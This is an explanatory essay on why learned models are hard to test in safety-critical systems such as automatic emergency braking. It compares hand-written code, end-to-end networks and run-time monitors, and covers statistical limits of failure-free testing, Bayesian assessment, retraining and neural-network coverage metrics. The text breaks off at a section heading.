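# How the difficulty of testing learned models shapes system design: procedural code, machine learning and run-time monitors

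## The basic ideas behind procedural code, learned models and run-time monitors

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or do serious damage, such as an airliner's flight controls, a reactor's shutdown system, or a car's brakes. Software has run much of this equipment for decades. Most of that software is procedural code, meaning that people wrote its steps and rules by hand. Engineers can read such a program, trace each part to a requirement, and test each part on its own. Systems built this way have a very good safety record, though software is only one reason for it. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation in 2022 was so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

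A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that an algorithm has fitted to example data. Nobody wrote the rules that those numbers amount to. Learned models are much better than hand-written programs at jobs such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, so designers want them in vehicles and aircraft. But there is far less of the evidence that safety engineers normally rely on, so a designer has to decide which jobs to give to a learned model and what to put around it.

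### One braking function, three ways to build it

Take a vehicle that must brake for an obstacle in its path.

In procedural code the function can be very short. A radar measures the distance to the obstacle and the speed at which the gap is closing. The program divides the distance by the speed to get the time to collision, and if that time falls below a threshold, it commands full braking. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), a paper on the engineering of autonomous systems, gives an example of such a rule: the brakes must come on when the vehicle senses a stationary obstacle and "the stopping distance at the current speed is less than 1 second". The wording is loose because it gives a distance in seconds, and an engineer would query it before writing any code. Written rules have the advantage that someone can find such a flaw by reading them, without driving anything.

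To build the same function by learning, a team collects camera images and labels each one "brake" or "do not brake". A training algorithm runs the images through a neural network, measures the errors with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. The trained network then takes in camera images and outputs brake commands. Engineers call this end-to-end learning when one model covers the whole path from sensor input to action, with few or no hand-written stages between.

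The last version keeps the trained network driving but adds a run-time monitor, a component that watches another one during operation and steps in when a stated condition is violated. Here the monitor is a small hand-written program that computes the time to collision, exactly as in the first version. It does nothing until that time drops below the threshold, then overrides the network and passes control to a backup controller, a simpler and trusted function that in this example only brakes hard. The threshold must leave enough distance to brake. Engineers call a state from which the backup controller can still keep the vehicle safe a recoverable state, and the monitor must act while the vehicle is still in one. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) proposes an arrangement of this type, a "monitor/actuator pair", to keep the most complex driving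 functions separate from simpler safety functions.

Real designs combine these components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Hand-written radar code computes the time to collision. When that time is below four seconds, a trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second trained model checks whether the image is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution). A hand-written rule engine then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. The system brakes only if the detection passes both checks. The developers call these two checks a "safety cage", which works in the opposite way from the monitor described above because it can prevent braking but cannot start it.

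### Specifications and training data

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough for someone to tell whether the system did it. SMIRK's top-level safety requirement is to brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". Each half of that phrase rules out one error. The "if" rules out a missed hazard, where the car fails to brake for a real pedestrian. The "only if" rules out a false alarm, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. (In a vehicle with no driver, the comfort about missed pedestrians disappears too.)

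Governments also write specifications. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the American standard on automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024. A new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. A manufacturer could try to meet those demands with written rules, a trained network or both.

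Regulators and carmakers have found it harder to agree on the numbers. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the carmakers' trade group sued to block the standard and considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. It cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

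Still, a requirement on the whole car doesn't determine what to require of the learned model inside it. Engineers can implement the written braking rule in several ways and check each implementation against the rule. But Harel and colleagues see no clear way to write a specification for a component that learned from positive and negative examples, whether to guide its developers or to give testers something to check it against. In practice, the training data fill much of the role that a written functional specification has for procedural code.

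SMIRK illustrates this well because its developers documented everything. They set target rates for the detector, such as 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and no more than 7% missed within 50 metres. A hand-written braking rule would not normally exempt 7% of cases. The developers also wrote twenty requirements for the data. For example, the images had to include distances from 10 to 100 metres and every angle from which the camera can capture an upright pedestrian. An inspector can check whether the data meet these requirements, but the requirements describe only the images. The training algorithm determines what behaviour the detector learns from them.

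The simulator offered eight human figures. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of them, two men and a woman, and held back a child, a construction worker and another woman for the final verification. The detector has no code specific to children, and none of its training images showed a child. Whether the car brakes for a child depends on how well the features learned from three adults apply to children, and the practical way to find out is to test it.

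Learned models are also harder to retest after a change. Suppose the detector misses people in dark coats. If the fault were in a written program, an engineer would edit a rule and trace which other parts depend on it, though the edit could still cause errors, sometimes in distant parts of the code. With a network, the team adds pictures of dark coats and trains again, and the algorithm adjusts parameters that the network also uses for light coats, children and empty roads. Behaviour can change anywhere in the input range. Most of the changes may be tiny, but the old test results no longer describe the new model, so the team has to run the tests again. This matters more when updates are frequent. Harel and colleagues observed in 2019 that Tesla might update the software in its cars every month.

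### The vocabulary of testing

A test needs some way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which testers call a test oracle. For the written braking rule, anyone can calculate from the distance and speed whether the brakes should come on. For the network, somebody must examine each image and record whether it contains a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers didn't have to do this because the simulator that drew the pedestrian also recorded which pixels belonged to it, but images from real roads don't come with that record. A system can also act correctly despite making a mistake. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory vehicle that misclassifies one of two posts but still passes neatly between them, so a tester who watched only the vehicle's path would record a success.

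Coverage measures how much of a program's structure, or of its range of inputs, the tests have exercised. The braking rule has two conditions (whether there is an obstacle and whether the time is below the threshold), so four tests cover every combination. An ordinary image network has hardly any branches. It performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so a test with a single image exercises almost the whole program but shows almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

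The range of inputs is hard to test because camera and radar data have a very large number of dimensions. According to the National Academies report, every input then lies far from every other, which makes it hard to define coverage. Borg and colleagues dealt with this by varying factors they could name, combining walking speeds, crossing angles, distances and pedestrian figures into 4,928 scenarios for training and testing. These scenarios cover the chosen factors thoroughly, but they don't include a second pedestrian or a wet windscreen.

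The developers could defend those omissions because they had declared an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. A narrow domain makes the evidence easier to collect but the product less useful.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether a system that meets the specification is what people needed. SMIRK's requirements cover pedestrians in upright poses, so a detector that ignored a person lying in the road could pass verification, and the problem would have to be caught in validation. The two checks are harder to keep separate with a learned model, because if nobody thought of people lying down, they are probably missing from both the training images and the test images.

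The failure rate is how often a component does the wrong thing, usually per hour of operation or per occasion on which the system needs it. According to the National Academies report, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, while established safety methods support failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because the share of still pictures misclassified is not the same quantity as the failure rate of a subsystem in service. A camera also captures the same pedestrian many times. SMIRK's requirements take this into account by specifying that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. But repeated images help only to the extent that the misses are independent, and five images taken within half a second are very similar.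 Even with a generous allowance for these differences, the gap is enormous, and no feasible amount of road testing could demonstrate a failure rate near 10⁻⁹.

Engineers of procedural systems close that gap with design-time assurance, which is evidence gathered before deployment that a component meets its requirements. The evidence includes test results, reviews, code analysis and the history of how the team built the component. The team often assembles it into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. SMIRK's safety case for its learned component needed 34 separate documents and data sets to cover one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. The design with a monitor uses run-time assurance instead. The designer meets a safety requirement with the monitor and a trusted response, rather than by fully assuring the monitored function at design time.

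### Safety requirements, performance requirements and four answers

"Do not hit anything" is a safety requirement, which a vehicle could easily meet by never leaving the garage. "Arrive quickly" is a performance requirement, and the reason for having the vehicle. The US braking standard uses "performance requirements" differently. In *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which the US government publishes online in the eCFR, the phrase covers crash avoidance, which is safety in the sense used here.

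The three versions of the braking function differ in which components implement the safety and performance requirements. In procedural code, separate rules can implement the two requirements, and a reviewer can find each rule. In an end-to-end network, the same parameters implement both. The training data and loss function set the balance between caution and speed, and no one can identify the part of the network that prevents collisions. In the monitored design, the network is responsible for performance, while the monitor and backup controller are responsible for safety. If they work as intended, a bad decision by the network only delays the passenger.

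This division is the main reason to use a monitor, because the smallest component is then the one that needs the strongest evidence. In 2016, Koopman and Wagner thought that certifying the complex driving algorithms themselves was still a significant challenge, but that this kind of architecture could make it possible to use existing software safety methods.

The division between the monitor and the network is not clean, however. A needless emergency stop on a fast road can cause a collision from behind, so a monitor that brakes too readily makes the car less safe as well as slower. The monitor can also meet the safety requirement only for hazards that its own sensors detect. If the radar misses a fallen branch, the network has to avoid it.

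Designers have four broad answers to the shortage of evidence about learned models:

- Keep the safety-critical decisions in procedural code, and use learned models only for tasks that written rules handle badly, such as reading traffic signs.
- Let the learned model act freely within limits that a run-time monitor and a backup controller enforce.
- Assure the learned model itself, with requirements, controlled data and verification strong enough to justify trusting its output.
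- Train one model for the whole task, and rely on experience from large-scale operation as the evidence that it is safe.

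## How much testing alone can show

All four answers start from a shortage of evidence about the learned model, and the obvious remedy is to test it for longer. In black-box testing, the tester feeds a system inputs and checks the outputs without looking inside. This works the same way on a hand-written braking program and on a neural network, because the tester does not need written rules to inspect. However, it takes a lot of testing to support a strict safety claim.

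### The bound from a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). After t hours with no failure, the tester wants to know how high λ could be before such a clean record would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if its probability is below 5%, so the tester sets e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 and solves for λ:

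λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t

If a system runs for some number of hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate per hour is about 3 divided by that number. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim a rate below 3 failures per 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one failure in 10⁹ hours, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on a single copy of the system. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate these figures in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

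The 95% describes the test rather than the system. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of ending without a failure. Even a system that exactly meets the target, failing once per 10⁹ hours on average, has only a 5% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would need to be about 28 times lower than the target.

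Software failures can be described by a rate, even though a program with the same input and internal state always does the same thing. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that failures occur at random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next or which of them will trigger a fault. The same is true of a trained network once its parameters are fixed.

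### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each hour is an independent trial. A thousand hours on the same dry stretch of motorway are closer to one trial repeated than to a thousand independent trials. The formula also assumes that test conditions match service conditions, that the system does not change, and that the testers notice every failure.

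Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in service to have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in the test record. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in the software. The operating record does not contain that combination. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two sets of inputs otherwise match. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working.

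Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. In principle, that is more than enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 10⁷ hours, which needs only 30 million failure-free hours. But the same complete sequence of inputs between start-up and shut-down will hardly ever occur twice, and they cannot see how anyone could show that future use will follow the same distribution as the logged use.

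Taken literally, that standard would rule out any statistical claim about driving, because no two journeys are the same. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, however, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat each mile as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure, and accept this as a workable approximation in many practical cases. The calculations below use the same approximation, which mostly favours the system under test.

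### Test times for aircraft and cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, and they calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure.

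| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten copies.

The calculation concerned procedural software, but it does not depend on how the software was made, so it applies unchanged to a learned model. Developers of a learned model have less evidence of other kinds, so they rely more on testing, which was already inadequate for hand-written code.

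Cars are cheaper and far more numerous than airliners. Koopman and Wagner imagined a fleet of a million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day, with a target of one catastrophic failure in 1,000 days. That is one failure in 10⁹ hours, similar to an aircraft requirement. By the 3/t formula, the public would have to use the whole fleet for 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a catastrophic failure before anyone could claim 95% confidence that it met the target.

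A less ambitious goal is to match human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. It assumes a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| Claim about deaths (95% confidence) | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
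| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The 275 million miles is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. At 25 mph, that rate is about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours, which is more than 250 times higher than one failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing that the fleet meets even this weaker standard would take over a decade. Smaller improvements on human drivers take more miles to show, and the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement.

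More common events are much easier to measure. If no failures occurred during the test, it would take 3.9 million miles to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles to show the same for reported crashes. A deployed fleet's crash records can therefore settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

### Why growth models do not help

Developers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. If the intervals between failures lengthen in a regular way, developers can fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to those intervals. They can then use it to predict the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version at length.

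Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. To meet the mission target above, a controller that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that level once the developers have removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs are very rare, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear.

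Even those figures depend on the model's curve holding eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to think that a model accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones. An aviation software standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the rate of finding defects, on the ground that none of these methods gave results "in which confidence can be placed".

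A growth curve suits a learned model even less well, because retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas each repair in Nagel and Skrivan's experiment removed one fault. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, nevertheless fitted growth models to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. Zhao and colleagues (2020) recommend using such forecasts to plan a test programme but argue against basing safety decisions on them.

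### Functions that are called rarely

Testing alone can be practical for a system that handles few inputs, an exception that Butler and Finelli worked out and then set aside. The total testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission and how quickly a tester can run each one. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a controller that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets the mission target. A system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles one input a month needs 16 days.

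Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and its designers can do little to reduce that rate. Systems that act rarely also tend to take longer to process each input, and someone has to decide whether each answer was right. These objections are fair for a flight controller but have less force for a protective function, such as a reactor's shutdown system or a vehicle's emergency stop, which acts only when something goes wrong.

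Engineers rate such a function by its probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an occasion when it must act. If the probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a function meets a target of 10⁻⁴ per demand therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and 99% confidence takes about 46,000. A simulator that takes one minute per demand would run 30,000 in about three weeks.

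A utility company tested the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in much this way. According to *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), the target was a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, which takes 4,603 failure-free demands to show with 99% confidence. The company owned a simulator, and all parties agreed that it produced realistic demands and that they could judge every response correctly. The target was modest because the reactor had backup protection, including a simple secondary system that used no software. Even so, the regulator based licensing on qualitative arguments and did not use the test.

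The same arithmetic gives one reason to put a hard safety claim on a small, rarely used component. A learned driver might get into danger at most once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor and backup controller might fail to handle at most one danger in 10,000. If the two figures can be multiplied, an unhandled danger arises at most once in 10⁹ hours. Testing the driver takes 300,000 hours without a danger, which 100 cars could drive in about four months, and testing the monitor and backup takes 30,000 dangers handled without a failure. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 billion hours of driving, though confidence in the combined claim may drop from 95% to 90%.

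The example generously assumes that the learned driver is already rather good. For comparison, the crash rate that Kalra and Paddock use for human drivers comes to about one reported crash in 21,000 hours at 25 mph. If the learned driver gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, the monitor has to reach 10⁻⁶ per demand, and the number of test demands rises to 3 million. The multiplication also assumes that the monitor does as well on the model's real mistakes as it did on the test demands. Fog that blinds both the model and the monitor would break this assumption, and Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that even separately written programs fail independently.

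A monitor in a car also has more chances to raise a false alarm than a reactor's shutdown system, because it checks the model's proposals many times a second. Its developers have to count both false alarms and missed hazards in service, which is difficult. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what happens when logs record that a monitor failed but not which kind of error it made. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

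### Simulation and prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and simulated over 10 billion. If all the simulated miles had been free of fatal crashes, the 3/t formula would give an upper limit of about 1/36 of the human death rate. That limit would apply to real roads only as far as the simulator produces the right situations at the right frequencies, with images that affect the network as real ones do. A reactor's shutdown system responds to a set of sensor readings, and the parties could agree that the simulator reproduced them, but a camera's view of a busy street is far harder to reproduce.

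Testers can save more time with importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous scenes more often than they really happen and correcting for it afterwards. If a scene makes up one in a million real miles and one in ten simulated miles, each simulated failure in it counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. Simulation is very good for finding failures but much weaker as proof that the remaining ones are rare. To apply the correction, testers have to know how common the scene is in reality, and a scene that nobody thought of gets no simulated miles.

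Another way to reduce the test mileage is to count what the developers knew before the test began. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor states a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. When failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks one for mathematical convenience may accidentally build in optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to autonomous vehicles, the assessor states only a confidence that the vehicle meets some engineering goal and a lower limit on the failure rate any real vehicle could have. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic answer.

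If no one dies during the test, the pessimistic prior puts all the probability that the vehicle meets the engineering goal exactly at the goal, and the rest at the edge of the range of death rates that the assessor wants to rule out. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim to establish is that the vehicle is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% confident in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the odds must rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

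So the saving comes from the prior, and 90% confidence that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver is a lot to have before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer with one large network and no such subsystem has far less evidence to justify it. The method also never supports a claim that the vehicle is safer than the engineering goal, however many miles it drives, and it can require far more driving than the classical method once people die. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method. One of the paper's authors, writing in a 2025 mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, said that strong claims remain hard to prove and that people still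 make them on seriously inadequate evidence.

### Updates and retraining

These totals all assume that the system stays the same while the evidence builds up. Developers rarely leave it unchanged for that long, and they have to fix any dangerous fault that testing reveals.

Littlewood and Wright asked what the reactor's owner should do after such a fix. A company that repeats the original test often enough will eventually pass, however bad the software, so they proposed a rule that takes the failure into account. If the software fails on the first demand, the repaired version has to pass 6,634 more. The number falls to 5,635 if the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, and to 2,033 if it comes on the last demand of the original test. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that the rule makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault. That omission matters more after retraining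 than after a small repair to written code.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car must drive after its software changes. Suppose that version A has driven the 69 million clean miles from the example above, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than A needed originally, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds to think that B meets the engineering goal. The same figures apply if the company keeps the same software and moves the car to a new city.

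A hundred test cars driving day and night would take over ten months to cover 19 million miles. Koopman and Wagner's fleet of a million vehicles would cover them in a day at 25 mph, but it would be running a new version that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Salako and Muhammad describe work on staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited exposure and expands it as safe operation builds confidence. This contains the risk but does not reduce the total driving needed to support a very strict claim. If the million-vehicle fleet got new software every month, and evidence from earlier versions did not count, a month without failures would give 30 million hours and a limit of one failure in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

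If a monitor stays the same through these updates, more of the evidence about it still applies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant as the learned model changes, if simple safety subsystems catch most of the model's failures. They call this a first approximation, because retraining also changes which failures reach the safety subsystem. A set of 30,000 demands based on the old model's mistakes may not represent the new model's.

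## The case for keeping safety-critical decisions in procedural code

Airliners have flown on hand-written flight software for decades, yet nobody has tested that software for anything like the million years in Butler and Finelli's calculation. Engineers also read the code, traced it to requirements, analysed it without running it and investigated the faults they found, and authorities approved it largely based on that work. People who want to keep safety-critical decisions in procedural code build their argument on this history. Testing alone is inadequate for both procedural code and learned models, so the other evidence matters most, and engineers can get much less of it for a learned model.

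Nobody knows how to turn this other evidence, such as a code review, into a failure rate, and a sceptic could fairly say that the procedural tradition has never proved its strictest claims either. But a fault in written code has to get past several quite different checks before it reaches service, whereas a learned model goes through fewer checks, most of them some form of test.

### Evidence that needs no test hours

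In the braking rule, an engineer can find the line that implements a given requirement, and can also start from any line and check which requirement it serves. The second check is often more useful because it exposes code that nobody asked for, and it should reveal something like the hidden maintenance mode in Ladkin and Littlewood's example. Requirements can't be traced as far into a trained network. SMIRK's developers could trace a requirement to a set of training images, but not to any particular parameter of the detector.

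Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The braking rule divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed, and when the gap is steady that speed is zero. An analysis tool will flag the possible division by zero whether or not any test happens to trigger it. Tools can also calculate the longest time a piece of code could take, which matters for brakes. Networks do well on some of this. They perform a fixed number of multiplications, so their running time is easier to bound than that of many written programs. But a proof that the arithmetic never overflows or runs late has no bearing on whether the network sees pedestrians. (Formal verification of networks tries to prove more than this, for limited properties.)

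When a written program fails, an engineer can replay the inputs, step through the code to the faulty line, and then search the rest of the program for the same mistake. When a network fails, the team can find the image that triggered the failure but no faulty line. Tools that extract approximate rules from a network may help, but Harel and colleagues expect a gap to remain in very large networks, where the extracted rules will not correspond to the network's actual mechanism as source code corresponds to the machine code compiled from it. Editing an extracted rule therefore does not correct the network, so the team has to retrain it, which can change its behaviour on any input.

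Tests also give weaker evidence when nobody knows the right answers. A tester can work out the right answers for the braking rule with a calculator. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero (2020) tried two substitutes for a test oracle, a source of correct answers, on a network that reads handwritten digits. One was a majority vote among three networks, and the other was a set of rules, some written by hand and others inferred from the training data and the network's known mistakes. Measured against the true labels, which Guerriero had kept aside, the network's failure rate was about 4% over 20,000 digits.

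The vote gave an estimated failure rate of about 1.5%. It missed every error that a second network shared and counted the tested network as right whenever all three disagreed. The rules gave an estimate of nearly 8%. Overestimating is safer, but it would have engineers investigating failures that never happened. This was also an easy task. Two of the hand-written rules relied on knowing in advance whether the digit was in the lower or upper half of the range, and a tester would have no such hint about a street scene.

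### Four tests for a braking decision

Structural coverage shows most clearly what written code offers. Suppose the braking decision has three conditions:

brake if (closing AND near) OR driver_brake

The car brakes if the gap to an obstacle is closing and the obstacle is near, or if the driver presses the pedal. These three conditions can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Executing the brake command takes one test, and testing both outcomes of the decision takes two. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires, for each condition, a pair of tests in which changing only that condition changes the outcome. Four of the eight combinations are enough to meet this requirement.

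| Test | closing | near | driver_brake | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "closing", tests 1 and 3 only in "near", and tests 3 and 4 only in "driver_brake". A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions might need only 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

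These four tests catch several likely mistakes. If the programmer typed OR in place of AND, the car would brake in test 2. If the programmer left out the pedal, the car would fail to brake in test 4. But if the brackets were misplaced, so that the rule read "closing AND (near OR driver_brake)", the program would still give the correct result in all four tests. The fault would be serious, because the car would ignore the pedal whenever the gap wasn't closing. A different fourth test, in which the gap is not closing, the obstacle is near and the driver brakes, would expose the error and satisfy MC/DC equally well, but MC/DC does not require the tester to choose it. A reviewer who reads the line has a good chance of noticing the misplaced bracket, which is why engineers want reviews as well as coverage.

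### Counting neurons

A single image executes almost all of a network's code, so ordinary code coverage cannot help decide when to stop testing. *TensorFuzz* (2018) makes the general point that coverage methods for ordinary programs do not carry over straightforwardly to networks. Researchers therefore tried measuring coverage by neurons. A neuron is a unit in a network that multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and passes on a number. In a common design, that number is zero unless the sum is positive. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has switched on, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage.

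*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage and compared it with line coverage of the Python code by running ten random test samples through each network. It concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough the testing was. Full neuron coverage is certainly harder to reach than full line coverage. All 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But full line coverage is very easy to reach in a network, so being a better measure than line coverage doesn't show that neuron coverage finds faults.

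There are good reasons to doubt that switching on every neuron during testing shows that a network has been tested thoroughly. A network with 1,000 on-off neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of activity, and a small set of images could switch on every neuron while producing only a handful of those patterns. Written programs have a similar problem with combinations of branches, but each branch usually corresponds to something in the requirements. A branch that checks "driver_brake", for example, depends on the brake pedal. A given neuron may respond to dark coats, lamp posts and wet tarmac alike, so switching it on once is little evidence that the network can find people in dark coats. A network's faults also don't usually sit in single neurons, so a tester can't rely on finding them by covering each neuron.

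One finer measure divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. MC/DC has also been adapted to neural networks. One form, described in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), checks whether a change in one neuron's sign can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates this measure and five others, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network for autonomous aircraft taxiing. The calculation is sound, but the "conditions" in this version of MC/DC are neurons, and no requirement specifies what any of them should do.

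Several teams have checked whether coverage goes with anything useful:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether higher coverage goes with more robust networks, meaning networks whose answers don't change when an input changes slightly. As the title states, the correlation was limited.
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) asked the question a safety engineer would ask, which is whether test sets with more coverage reveal more faults. The experimenters took test sets of five sizes for six combinations of model and data, and applied seven coverage criteria. For each of the 210 resulting configurations they calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the number of faults. They concluded that coverage metrics "are not a good indicator of fault detection".
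- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment by Yan and colleagues. Model quality did not rise steadily with coverage, and the examples that improved coverage were no more effective than others.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. Newer measures are disputed too. Yuan and colleagues proposed one based on whole layers of a network, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) re-examined their evidence. It accepts the design of their experiment on using the measure to generate test inputs, but objects to the experiments meant to show that the measure can judge the quality of a test set. So coverage may still help testers search for failures, but a certifier needs it to judge whether the testing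 was adequate.

Researchers also disagree about how well structural coverage predicts fault detection in ordinary programs. But engineers of critical software also use coverage to find code that tests written from the requirements never reached, and this use doesn't depend on how well coverage predicts fault detection. They can then ask what the unreached code is for, a question that isn't well defined for an unreached neuron.

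### Equal scores, different behaviour

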